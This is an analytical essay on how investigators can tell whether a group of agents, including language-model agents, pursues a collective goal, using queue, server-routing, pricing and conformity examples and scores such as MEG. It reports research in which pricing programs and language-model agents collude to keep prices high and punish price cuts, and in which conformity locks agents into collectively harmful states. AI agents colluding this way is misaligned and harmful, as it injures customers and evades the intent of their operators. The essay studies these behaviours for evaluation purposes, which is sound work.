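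Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, argue that a goal-directed thing is directed by a field outside it. On that view, the soil's temperature gradient directs the ants. A shared queue could similarly direct a set of agents, even if they never communicated. The cybernetic criteria can therefore show that something regulates a variable without showing whether the group or each member does it.

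### Goals that fail and goals that compete

All these criteria require the system to reach its goal, at least much of the time. Lee and McShea recount the philosopher Israel Scheffler's 1959 objection that people search for things that do not exist, such as the philosopher's stone, and no signal from such a thing can correct their course. Ehring made a related objection to Nagel in 1984. Nagel required a goal-directed system to be capable of finding the right combination of variables to achieve its goal, and no system can do that if the goal is impossible.

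One reply is that searchers can respond to evidence about what they are looking for even when it doesn't exist. Suppose a team of agents is looking for a software bug, but the crash was caused by a faulty memory chip. An investigator could add a misleading line to the error log that points to one file. If the agents test that file, find nothing and move on, they are adjusting their behaviour to what they learn about the supposed bug. *Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) approaches goal-directedness through mistakes, which also makes room for failure, since a wrong move is a mistake only if there was something to get right.

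A drawback of this reply is that the investigator must judge what the agents treat as evidence and can no longer rely on one measured variable.

Scheffler also objected that one behaviour can fit many goals. A thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees also keeps the liquid in the room's thermometer at a certain height, so a record of ordinary days cannot show which of the two is its goal. The best response is to create conditions in which the room's temperature and the liquid's height no longer change together, for example by putting the thermometer in a bucket of ice. If the heating carries on as before, the thermostat was not regulating the height of the liquid. This method can eliminate goals but cannot narrow them to exactly one, because other goals will always fit every test so far.

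### The queue under changed arrivals

In the queue example, 60 jobs arrive each hour, and both versions settle at 100 waiting jobs. Suppose a customer submits 60 extra jobs at once, so that the queue jumps to 160. In version A, the agents now complete 90 jobs an hour, and the excess over 100 shrinks at an hourly rate of half its current size:

excess after *t* hours = 60 × e^(−0.5*t*).

Half the excess is gone after about 1.4 hours, and about eight extra jobs remain after four.

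Version B also recovers, but unlike in version A, the queue must dip below 100 first, because the agents initially raise *b* and can bring it back to 1 only while the queue is below 100. If they adjust *b* slowly, the dip is shallow and ordinary variation in arrivals could easily hide it.

A lasting change in arrivals distinguishes the versions much more clearly. If 80 jobs arrive every hour, the queue in version A settles at *Q* = 140, where 10 + 0.5*Q* = 80. In version B, the agents keep raising *b* until the queue returns to 100, which happens when 10*b* + 50 = 80, so *b* = 3.

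| Arrivals per hour | Version A settles at | Version B settles at | Value of *b* in version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | 100 | 0 |
| 60 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 70 | 120 | 100 | 2 |
| 80 | 140 | 100 | 3 |

On Sommerhoff's account, version A is still goal-directed to some degree. Suppose *b* cannot go below 0 and no agent can complete more than nine jobs an hour. If the outcome is a queue of exactly 100, version A achieves it at one arrival rate, and version B achieves it from 50 to just under 90 arrivals an hour. If any queue between 80 and 120 will do, version A achieves the outcome from 50 to 70 arrivals an hour and version B from 40 to just under 90. Accepting a wider range of queue lengths makes the versions look more alike.

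Above 90 arrivals an hour, version B fails and its queue grows without limit. The agents keep raising *b*, although none of them can work any faster. The note would give an investigator evidence of what the group was regulating, even though the queue never returned to 100.

The change to 80 arrivals an hour also helps with Scheffler's problem of competing goals. When 60 jobs arrive each hour and 100 are waiting, a new job waits 100 minutes for its turn, so on quiet days version B could be regulating the waiting time instead of the length of the queue. At 80 arrivals an hour, a group that kept the wait at 100 minutes would let the queue grow to about 133 jobs. Version B returns the queue to 100 and the wait falls to 75 minutes, which rules out waiting time as the goal. Version B could still be regulating the disk space that waiting jobs take up, and testing that would require submitting larger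 jobs.

Nagel's requirement is less help here than it was with the marble. In version A, an agent's instructions tie its speed to the length of the queue, but no law of nature does, and an engineer could rewrite the instructions. If only laws of nature can make two variables dependent, almost any linked variables in software count as independent, and version A passes. A stricter reading would also count links that the system's own rules create. Version A would then fail, because the length of the queue fixes each agent's speed, but a simple thermostat would fail too.

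A return to about 100 also doesn't show how the agents achieve it. Ten agents with no shared note could each do nothing until 98.8 jobs are waiting, then complete five jobs an hour for every job above that number. The queue would settle at 100 when 60 jobs arrive each hour and at 100.4 when 80 do. In a noisy log, no one could tell these agents from version B by where the queue settles, even though they never adjust anything they share.

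The result at 80 arrivals is good evidence that something in version B speeds up the work to bring the queue back to 100. But the result would be the same if only one agent edited the note and the other nine obeyed it. Keeping the queue at 100 would then be that one agent's goal, and the investigator would have to remove agents or cut their access to the note to find out whether this was the case.

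## Stable outcomes that nobody is aiming at

In version B, the queue returns to 100 because at least one agent is trying to keep it there, but many outcomes are stable without any agent trying to maintain them. Members pursuing their own aims can reach the same pattern from many starting points, and return to it after a perturbation, even though none of them intended it. This is probably the main way that tests based on steadiness produce false positives for collective goals.

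### Invisible-hand explanations

Adam Smith thought that people who pursue their private interests in a free market also serve the common good, as if guided by an invisible hand. *Invisible-Hand Explanations* (Nozick, 1994) uses the phrase for any explanation in which a pattern that looks designed comes from agents who have no such pattern in mind. In what Nozick calls an equilibrium process, each member adjusts to its local conditions, which changes the conditions for its neighbours, and the adjustments add up to the pattern. In a filtering process, something eliminates whatever doesn't fit the pattern. For example, the trading programs in a market might all look cautious only because owners switched off the reckless ones after they lost money.

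Thomas Schelling's model of housing is a well-known equilibrium process. *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered* (Curren, 1987) describes a version with 35 black and 35 white households placed at random along a line. Each household wants only that its own colour not be in the minority among its own house and the four on either side. A dissatisfied household moves to the nearest place where it would be satisfied. After two rounds of moving, everyone is satisfied and the line has become six segregated clusters, although no household wanted segregation.

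Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who wrote the first detailed analysis of such explanations in 1978, said they must describe a mechanism, starting from a stage without the pattern and showing, stage by stage, how separate actions combine to produce it. Curren argues that the explanation must also identify what drives each stage to the next. In Schelling's model, this is the households' preferences together with where they currently live. Curren also separates how a pattern arose from why it lasts. Explaining why it lasts requires showing how the parts keep one another in place. Schelling's clusters last because no household has a reason to move. Saying that a group's behaviour "just emerged" provides none of this, so it is not yet a member-level explanation.

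Most definitions require the members to be unaware of the pattern, but Tieffenbach (2013), in *Invisible-hand explanations*, thinks this is too strict. She uses Searle's example of businessmen who learned at business school that they can best help humanity by being selfish. Each intends to help humanity this way and knows that the others do too, yet they are not doing it together. On Tieffenbach's account, an invisible-hand explanation excludes joint action, but the members may foresee and even want the outcome. This distinction is useful for language-model agents, which have learned from a lot of text about markets. An agent that writes "we all do better if prices stay high" has the outcome in mind, but may still be looking after only its own profits.

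### Ten agents and two servers

For some groups, mathematicians can prove that selfish choices settle down. In 1973, Robert Rosenthal studied games in which players choose among shared resources, such as roads, and the benefit of using each one depends on how many players choose it. He found a function of everybody's choices, now called a *potential*, that changes by exactly as much as a player's own benefit whenever that player alone switches. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley later studied all the games that have such a function, which they called potential games, and showed that each is equivalent to one of Rosenthal's.

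Suppose ten agents each send their work to server A or server B. The delay on A, in seconds, equals the number of agents using it, *x*. The delay on B is always 6. Each agent cares only about its own delay, and they switch one at a time. The potential is

*x*(*x* + 1)/2 + 6(10 − *x*).

When *x* agents are on A and another switches from B to A, its delay changes from 6 to *x* + 1. The potential changes by the same amount, *x* + 1 − 6. An agent switches only if this shortens its own delay, so every switch lowers the potential. There are only finitely many arrangements, so the switching must eventually stop, at a Nash equilibrium.

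| Agents on A | Delay on A | Potential | Total delay of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 3 | 48 | 51 |
| 5 | 5 | 45 | 55 |
| 6 | 6 | 45 | 60 |
| 7 | 7 | 46 | 67 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 100 |

The agents stop with five or six on A, where the potential has its lowest value, 45. If somebody moves all ten to A, agents leave until six remain. If somebody moves all ten to B, five return to A. The group therefore recovers from perturbations and reaches nearly the same state from opposite starting points.

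The agents do not reach the state that would suit them best as a group. Total delay is lowest, at 51 seconds, with three agents on A. But an agent on B can then cut its own delay from 6 seconds to 4 by switching to A, so it does. The switch adds one second to the delay of each of the three agents already there.

There is a reasonable case for saying that the group "wants" to minimise the potential. The potential predicts which way the group will move from any arrangement and where it will stop, and Hammond and colleagues would accept that kind of predictive success as grounds for ascribing a goal. As with the actor and critic, correctly explaining what each member does doesn't refute the claim.

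The case against treating the potential as the group's goal is that it adds nothing to what we already knew. No agent calculates it, and it isn't stored in any file. To write it down, we had to know how each agent's delay depends on its choice, and every prediction we get from it already follows from the agents' selfishness. If an engineer changes the speed of a server, the potential changes too, and the group moves to the new minimum without resistance.

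The second answer is more useful to an investigator. No experiment on the servers could distinguish a group that wants to minimise the potential from ten agents that want short delays, so assuming a group goal does not help predict anything that the agents' own aims would not. *Is the Invisible Hand an Agent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends using the market as a stress test for theories of agency. A theory that cannot handle the market is probably too narrow, and one that too easily counts it as an agent is probably too loose. A theory under which every potential game has a goal is too loose to identify which groups will resist correction.

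### Pricing programs that punish

The server agents don't react to one another's behaviour except by avoiding a crowd. Pricing programs can do more. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two learning programs compete in a simulated market. In each period, a program saw both of the previous period's prices and chose one of 15 prices for its own product. It kept a table estimating the long-run profit from each choice after each pair of prices, which makes 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each period it revised one of them:

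new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the new situation).

Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight given to future profit. At first the programs chose at random, and they did so less often over time. They couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to keep prices high.

The experimenters ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. Most sessions ran until neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. The programs then earned 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make compared with ordinary competition.

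High prices don't prove that programs are colluding. Calvano and colleagues cite earlier work by Waltman and Kaymak in which learning programs restricted their output, and so raised prices, even when they had no memory and took no account of the future. Such programs cannot deter each other from competing, and may have failed to learn how to compete.

Calvano and colleagues therefore disturbed their trained pairs by forcing one program to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would earn it the most in that period. They then let both programs carry on. The other program responded by cutting its price too. Both then raised their prices gradually, and in most cases they had returned to their original prices after five to seven periods. The punishment made the forced cut unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

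After small forced price cuts, both programs charged even less than the forced price before returning to their usual prices. Calvano and colleagues argue that this overshooting is hard to reconcile with a stable system returning mechanically to rest, but makes sense as punishment. The overshooting does rule out a simple pull towards the usual price, but it is still the product of two fixed tables. Once a pair has finished learning, these tables determine the next two prices from the last two. In 92 percent of sessions, they lead back to the usual prices from every possible starting point.

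The high prices can be explained well at the level of the individual programs. Each program keeps its price high because the other's reaction would make a cut unprofitable. At the settings the experimenters examined most closely, both programs were playing a best response to each other in about half the sessions, and they were usually close to doing so in the rest. Someone who watched only the prices could still easily conclude that the pair has a goal, because it defends a price by discouraging departures from it.

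Two further experiments help to decide whether the pairs were pursuing high joint profits. In one, the programs gave less weight to the future. Cartel prices would still have earned such a pair the most in each period, but later punishment matters little to a program that discounts it heavily. As δ fell to 0.35, the pair's share of the extra cartel profit dropped from over 80 percent to 16 percent, and up to 12 points of that could come from having only 15 prices to choose from. (The share rose slightly again at even lower values, which the experimenters attribute to a side effect on the speed of learning.)

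In the other experiment, one program had lower costs. To maximise joint profit, it would have had to sell more and its rival less, but the programs settled on prices that gave the less efficient one a disproportionate part of the gain. At the largest cost difference, together they earned 71 percent of the extra profit available to a cartel, compared with 85 percent when costs were equal. They had no means of paying each other, so the less efficient program might have lost money by selling less. In both experiments, the outcome followed what each program could gain for itself.

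These results concern what new pairs learn, and are weaker evidence of how an already trained pair would respond. If the experimenters switched off learning and then changed a program's costs, the pair would keep charging the same prices, because its tables depend only on past prices. An observer could mistake this for commitment to a goal, when the programs just couldn't detect the change.

### Language models that set prices

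Calvano and colleagues' programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that in markets with a few sellers, language-model agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level on their own. Their results extend to auctions. Seemingly harmless differences in the wording of the instructions strongly affected how high prices went, and concern about price wars was one reason they were high. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose how much of several products to supply, rather than what to charge, divided the market between them.

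An agent that keeps its price high because it fears a price war has an ordinary selfish motive. The effect of the instructions' wording also suggests that an investigator should check each agent's instructions before looking for a goal in the group. Neither finding rules out a collective goal, because changing every agent's instructions could change that goal too.

Much also depends on how researchers define collusion. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and colleagues study prices above the competitive level that AI-based programs reach without any human designing them to collude. Calvano and colleagues also require a scheme of rewards and punishments. A group could meet the first definition by mistake, as Waltman and Kaymak's forgetful programs may have done. The debate hasn't settled. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (October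 2026) cites one study of how fragile AI agents' collusion is and another that describes the risk as serious enough to justify certifying agents before they make market decisions.

### Agreement on an arbitrary option

The agents in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) had nothing to gain, unlike pricing agents, which have profits to protect. Each agent supported one of two meaningless options, and the group started evenly split. The experimenters repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents and their current choices, and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier turns, and the prompt did not tell them to agree with anyone. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026.

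Call the options A and B, and let *m* be the fraction of agents supporting A minus the fraction supporting B. The probability that an agent chooses A is then approximately

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. The same formula describes atoms in a simple physical model of a magnet, where each atom tends to point the way most of the others do.

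Suppose 30 of 50 agents support A, so that *m* = 0.2. If β is 2, the next agent has a 69 percent chance of choosing A, which is more than the 60 percent who already support it, so the majority tends to grow. If β is 0.5, the chance is only 55 percent and the majority tends to shrink. The dividing line is β = 1. To reach full agreement in a reasonable time, a group needs a β above roughly half the natural logarithm of its size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

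In groups of 50, agents running on GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. For most models, β fell as the group got larger, which implies a maximum size for groups that can agree. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this maximum at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they examined.

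De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that every model followed the same law. In the preprint, however, GPT-3.5 Turbo fitted the formula badly and tended to go against small majorities.

Later measurements cast more doubt on the size limits than on the formula. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) covers six models and attributes the limits to perception, because agents recognised a three-to-one majority at every group size but had more trouble with narrow majorities in long lists. De Marzo and colleagues had attributed the decline to the social setting, because they found no major difference in simple counting tasks as the lists grew. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), which used three newer models and groups of 20 to 500, β stayed about the same or rose slightly as groups grew. The limits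 may therefore depend on the model and prompt.

When β is high, agreement is very stable. If an experimenter switches five of 50 agents from A to B, they soon switch back. But if the experimenter switches 40, the whole group is likely to settle on B, so A was never its goal. De Marzo and colleagues also happened to produce some evidence that the goal isn't agreement itself, when they labelled the options "yes" and "no" and kept swapping the labels at random. The models were so biased towards the word "yes" that an agent did not reliably join the others even when they were unanimous, although agreement was still possible.

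A stable outcome that nobody is aiming at can still be harmful. De Marzo told Öz that conformity alone can lead individually well-behaved agents into a stable state that is bad collectively. The same conformity could also establish conventions in simulated societies. The remedy for a bad stable state is to change what the members respond to, and if there is no collective goal, they will not look for a way around the change.

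### Making the equilibrium and the goal come apart

In the experiments with short-sighted programs and with the word "yes", a change in conditions made the members' own aims lead to one outcome and the supposed collective goal to another. An investigator can design a test on the same principle. The investigator chooses a condition that can be changed and calculates, for different settings of it, where the members would settle if each pursued only its own aim and what the supposed goal would require. The investigator then picks a setting where the two predictions differ clearly, waits for the group to settle and checks which prediction was right.

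Suppose one person sees five agents on each server and claims that the group wants to share the work equally, while another claims that it wants the lowest total delay.

| Conditions | Selfish agents put on A | Equal sharing requires | Lowest total delay requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, B's delay is 6 | 5 or 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 agents, B's delay is 8 | 7 or 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 agents, B's delay is 2 | 1 or 2 | 5 | 1 |
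| 20 agents, B's delay is 6 | 5 or 6 | 10 | 3 |

Slowing B to 8 seconds is a good test because all three predictions differ. Speeding it up to 2 seconds would be a poor test because a single agent on A could be either selfish or serving the group. The change from 60 to 80 arrivals in the queue example was a test of the same kind.

For language-model agents, the first step is the hardest, because nobody can determine their aims from their weights. An investigator could instead borrow from De Marzo and colleagues' method by showing a single agent many invented situations, recording its choices, and using them to predict what a whole group will do. If the group behaves differently from the prediction, the member-level explanation is at least incomplete. The investigator has to use the same prompts that the agents see in the group, because wording had a large effect on the pricing agents.

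A group that follows the alleged goal has passed a real test, but each member might have that goal individually. If each of the ten server agents had instructions to minimise everyone's total delay, an agent on B would switch to A only if two or fewer others were there, because joining *x* others adds 2*x* + 1 seconds to the total delay on A and saves 6 on B. The group would settle with three agents on A without exchanging any messages.

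## Predicting the group as if it had a goal

An investigator can slow a server, wait to see where the agents settle, and check which of two accounts of the group better predicts the result. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made this kind of predictive success the criterion for having a goal. On his view, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as though it had them helps to predict what it does. Researchers have since turned the idea into scores that a computer can calculate, but they developed these scores for single agents. Anyone who applies them to a group has to choose carefully what to compare the group's goal with.

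### Three stances

Dennett distinguishes three strategies for predicting a system. Someone who takes the *physical stance* applies the laws of physics to what the system is made of. Someone who takes the *design stance* asks what the system's designer built it to do and assumes it works as designed. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent, works out what such an agent would believe and want, and predicts it will act accordingly.

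In version B of the queue example, an observer who takes the intentional stance assumes that the group wants 100 jobs waiting. She correctly predicts that the queue will return to 100 after arrivals rise to 80 an hour, even if she doesn't know about the shared note. An engineer who takes the design stance makes the same prediction by reading the agents' instructions. Programs have designers, so an explanation based on design is often the strongest alternative to one based on a group goal. The design stance is less useful with language models, because their instructions leave so much of their behaviour unspecified.

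*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three cases based on Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that proposes good moves even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal.

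Dennett's 1991 essay "Real Patterns" argues that a pattern in some data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item, even if nobody has found that description. By this standard, a goal is real, and not just a convenience for the observer, insofar as ascribing it captures a pattern that other simple descriptions miss. The description may contain errors, as long as its simplicity outweighs them. Samengo's gas example involves the same trade-off. "The gas wants to shrink" is a good model while the demon at the door works every day, but if the demon stops working on weekends, an observer needs a more complicated model.

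### Agents and devices

One can compare two stances numerically by taking the natural logarithm of the probability each assigned to what happened. The score is measured in *nats*. It is never above zero, and a score closer to zero is better. If one stance scores one nat higher than the other, it assigned the observed behaviour about 2.7 times the probability.

Orseau and colleagues use such probabilities to calculate how likely a system is to be an "agent", which pursues a goal, or a "device", which just responds to its inputs. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

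P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

Each term on the right is a weighted average over many specific models. In the experiments, a triangle moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The device models predicted its next move from its last move and the square in front of it, which gave 24 possible situations. In the agent models, the triangle headed for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some proportion of mistakes.

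| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | −18.0 | −37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | −18.2 | −11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | −83.5 | −72.0 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | −20.1 | −45.6 | Device |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | −64.5 | −30.3 | Agent |
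| Moved at random for 100 steps | −141.6 | −144.1 | Device, with 92 percent probability |

The triangle that took 66 steps shows that a clumsy system can still count as an agent. But the verdict depends heavily on which models are compared. For the triangle that changed balloons, the agent models could switch goals partway. Without this option they scored −92.1, which is worse than the device models.

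The device models also had less information, because they used only the square ahead while the agent models planned with a map of the whole grid. A device model that included the triangle's position could have learned a route to the balloon. Orseau and colleagues discuss a more general version that allows any computable device and gives shorter programs more weight. In that version, a device can contain a general-purpose planner, so describing the system in terms of goals can shorten the description by at most the fixed length of the planner's program. The advantage can be larger if the observer also counts computing time.

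### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

A verdict of "agent" or "device" leaves open how strongly a system pursues a goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a continuous score called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It is the amount by which the assumption that a system is pursuing a goal predicts its actions better than random guessing does:

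MEG = max over *m* of the average of Σ [ln *m*(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*)].

Here *d* is the action taken, *s* is the information available when the system chose it, *n* is the number of possible actions, and the sum runs over all the system's decisions. Each *m* is a model of how something pursuing the goal might act. When the investigator knows which utility function to test, the calculation has four steps:

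1. List the decisions and calculate the expected utility of each action.
2. For each average utility that the system could achieve, find the most random way of acting that achieves it. Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name. For a single decision, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes nearly certain.
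3. Choose the β that best predicts the system's actual behaviour.
4. Subtract the score of random guessing.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80 percent of the time. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. With the best-fitting β, which is ln 2 (about 0.69), the model predicts a move towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The model's average score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, and random guessing scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always went for the cheese would have an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoided it would have the same MEG, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the same utility function.

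When the utility function is unknown, the investigator searches over many candidates at once, for instance by using a neural network to assign a utility to each state. The search starts with a guess and compares the utility the real system obtains with the utility obtained by the model of that system. If the real system does better, the search raises β. It adjusts the network in a similar way and repeats until the predictions stop improving. The search can miss the best function, so the result is a lower bound.

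MacDermott and colleagues tried both calculations on a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. As they made the agent act at random more often, both scores fell towards zero. In a second experiment, they kept the agent's behaviour optimal and enlarged the goal from one square to four. The score for the true goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching a bigger target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. The score from the search stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent kept heading for the nearest goal squares, and a goal made up of only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true goal did.

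A system's MEG score is zero for any outcome it cannot influence. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system's decisions affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, its score for the intermediate outcome is at least as high as its score for the final one. Suppose the queue agents affect customer satisfaction only through the length of the queue. A high score for queue length then wouldn't show whether the group is pursuing queue length for its own sake. Calculating MEG also requires running other ways of acting in the same environment, so logs alone are not enough. A score from one set of conditions may not hold in another.

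### Language models that could do better

A low MEG score may mean that a system is incapable of doing better rather than that it isn't trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with a different measure:

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

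In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks and could measure each block as often as it liked with a noisy instrument. The experimenters first tested how accurately the model measured blocks when that was its only job. They then simulated a builder with the same accuracy that always picked the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. If random towers averaged 15 centimetres, the simulated builder's towers averaged 17 and the model's averaged 16, the model would score 0.5.

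Everitt and colleagues queried eight models in March and April 2025. All eight took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task, and most did not use their abilities fully. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models ranked roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects something fairly stable about them. But the measure covers only the goal in the prompt, and a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing another goal from its training, such as finishing quickly.

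The same fraction could measure how much of the group members' combined ability goes towards an outcome. A low score might reflect poor coordination rather than the lack of a shared aim, as when Carlini's agents overwrote one another's fixes.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to move to a goal square on grids of different sizes. Rotating or reflecting a grid did not significantly change the model's performance. But the model was drawn to a key that served no purpose. It picked up the key in 17 percent of trials, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were towards the key.

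The experimenters then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. On average, about 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have come from an inaccurate picture of the grid. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the model's moves generally fitted the real grid better than the reconstruction. Simple changes to the internal activity also did not reliably change the model's moves, so Arghal and colleagues could not establish that the reconstructed picture was guiding those moves.

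### What a group's goal has to beat

Neither Orseau and colleagues nor MacDermott and colleagues apply their scores to groups. The extension below is not theirs, and its examples are invented.

MEG adds up the scores for several decisions, so an investigator could treat every member's choice as a decision by one large agent and compare the result with random guessing. This method would find goals in unrelated habits. Suppose two agents each choose server A or server B each round. Agent 1 chooses A 95 percent of the time, agent 2 chooses B 95 percent of the time, and neither responds to the other. They end up on different servers in 90.5 percent of rounds. A model in which the pair wants to stay apart beats random guessing by 0.38 nats a round, but two separate models, one for each agent's habit, together beat it by 0.99 nats.

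The baseline should therefore be the best set of member-level models:

group gain = score of the best goal-based model of the group − score of the best set of member-level models.

In the example of the two habits, the gain is negative. Now suppose each agent chooses each server half the time, but they end up on different servers in 95 percent of rounds.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | How often it happens | Probability from separate models | Probability from the "stay apart" model |
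|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 47.5% | 0.25 | 0.475 |
| B | A | 47.5% | 0.25 | 0.475 |
| A | A | 2.5% | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| B | B | 2.5% | 0.25 | 0.025 |

The separate models score ln 0.25 = −1.386 nats a round, and the joint model scores 0.95 ln 0.475 + 0.05 ln 0.025 = −0.892. The gain is 0.495 nats a round, calculated from the unrounded scores. After ten rounds, the likelihood ratio is typically about 140 to 1 in favour of the joint model. MEG would use the same joint model, with β = ln 19, for a pair that gets a utility of 1 for being apart and 0 for being together.

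This is overwhelming evidence that something connects the two agents' choices, but it is much weaker evidence of a goal. Suppose agent 2 chooses second and can see where agent 1 went. A member-level explanation may include what each member sees, so the model of agent 2 should use agent 1's choice. Agent 1's choice still scores −0.693, but agent 2's now scores −0.199, so the total is −0.892 and the gain disappears.

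Something outside both agents could also link their choices. Suppose they choose simultaneously, once a minute, and each runs a scheduling script that reads the same clock. Agent 1 uses A in even-numbered minutes and B in odd ones. Agent 2's script does the reverse, but it misfires in 5 percent of rounds. An investigator who doesn't know about the clock will find the same gain of 0.495, but one who does can predict agent 1 perfectly and agent 2 with a score of −0.199. The separate models then score 0.693 nats a round higher than "stay apart".

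Finding the clock does not refute the goal either, because two agents that wanted to avoid each other might have agreed to use it. While the clock runs, they would leave the same record as two agents that were merely following scripts, so no score calculated from that record can distinguish the two cases, however long the record is. The investigator has to stop the clock and see whether the agents find another way to keep to different servers. In causal models, the definition of an agent includes a related test, which is to change the consequences of a choice and check whether the choice changes too.

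If the two accounts predict equally well, Dennett's appeal to economy might still favour the group goal. A common statistical rule penalises a model by half the natural logarithm of the number of observations for every number it has to learn from the data. Over 1,000 rounds, that is about 3.5 nats per number. Suppose ten agents share the two servers and each reacts to how many agents, from 0 to 10, were on A in the previous round. A table of eleven probabilities for each agent contains 110 numbers, for a penalty of about 380 nats, while a group goal with one adjustable number has a penalty of 3.5. But if the agents are copies of one model with the same instructions, a single table may be enough for all ten, which reduces the penalty to about 38. The group goal's advantage in simplicity is therefore much smaller when the agents are identical.

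### Does the goal depend on the observer?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of its examples, the mouse is looking for cheese in a maze that contains none. Every path is equally good for getting cheese, so MEG is zero for both a determined search and aimless wandering. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. The mouse's choice affects the outcome only if the investigator counts arriving from the left and arriving from the right as different outcomes.

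Rajcic and Søgaard also object that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might want the cheese now or only to secure it for later. They conclude that a score describes how well a modelling framework fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

They think looking inside the system doesn't help, because systems with different mechanisms can pursue the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks, and a classifier given only the networks' weights could not identify which task a network had learned. This result is narrow because the classifier had to find a common pattern in the weights of many separate networks. Arghal and colleagues, by contrast, recovered useful information from the activity of a single model as it worked.

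Abel, Barreto and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agency in general in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). They use a definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that an observer has to make a choice before applying each condition, and they call the set of choices a reference frame. For example, a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees can count as having that as its goal. Whether a system adapts also depends on which changes in behaviour the observer counts. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

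A follower of Dennett can accept much of this. A train's speed also depends on the frame of reference, but once people agree on a frame, they can be right or wrong about the speed. Similarly, anyone who uses the paper's variables and utility function for the mouse will calculate a MEG of 0.19. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power could be used to choose between frames. By that standard, the broken thermostat no longer counts as having a goal, because "it is stuck at 20" predicts everything that "it wants 20" does and is no more complicated.

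The problem of detail is harder to answer. Tests can rule out some goals but never all except one, as with Scheffler's thermostat, and the same ambiguity arises when investigators infer a group's goal from its logs. A Dennettian can accept several equally good descriptions, since Dennett never claimed that a goal is a particular object inside the system. Investigators who want to know what a group will do next can often accept them too, as long as the remaining candidates imply the same behavior in the situations that worry the investigators.

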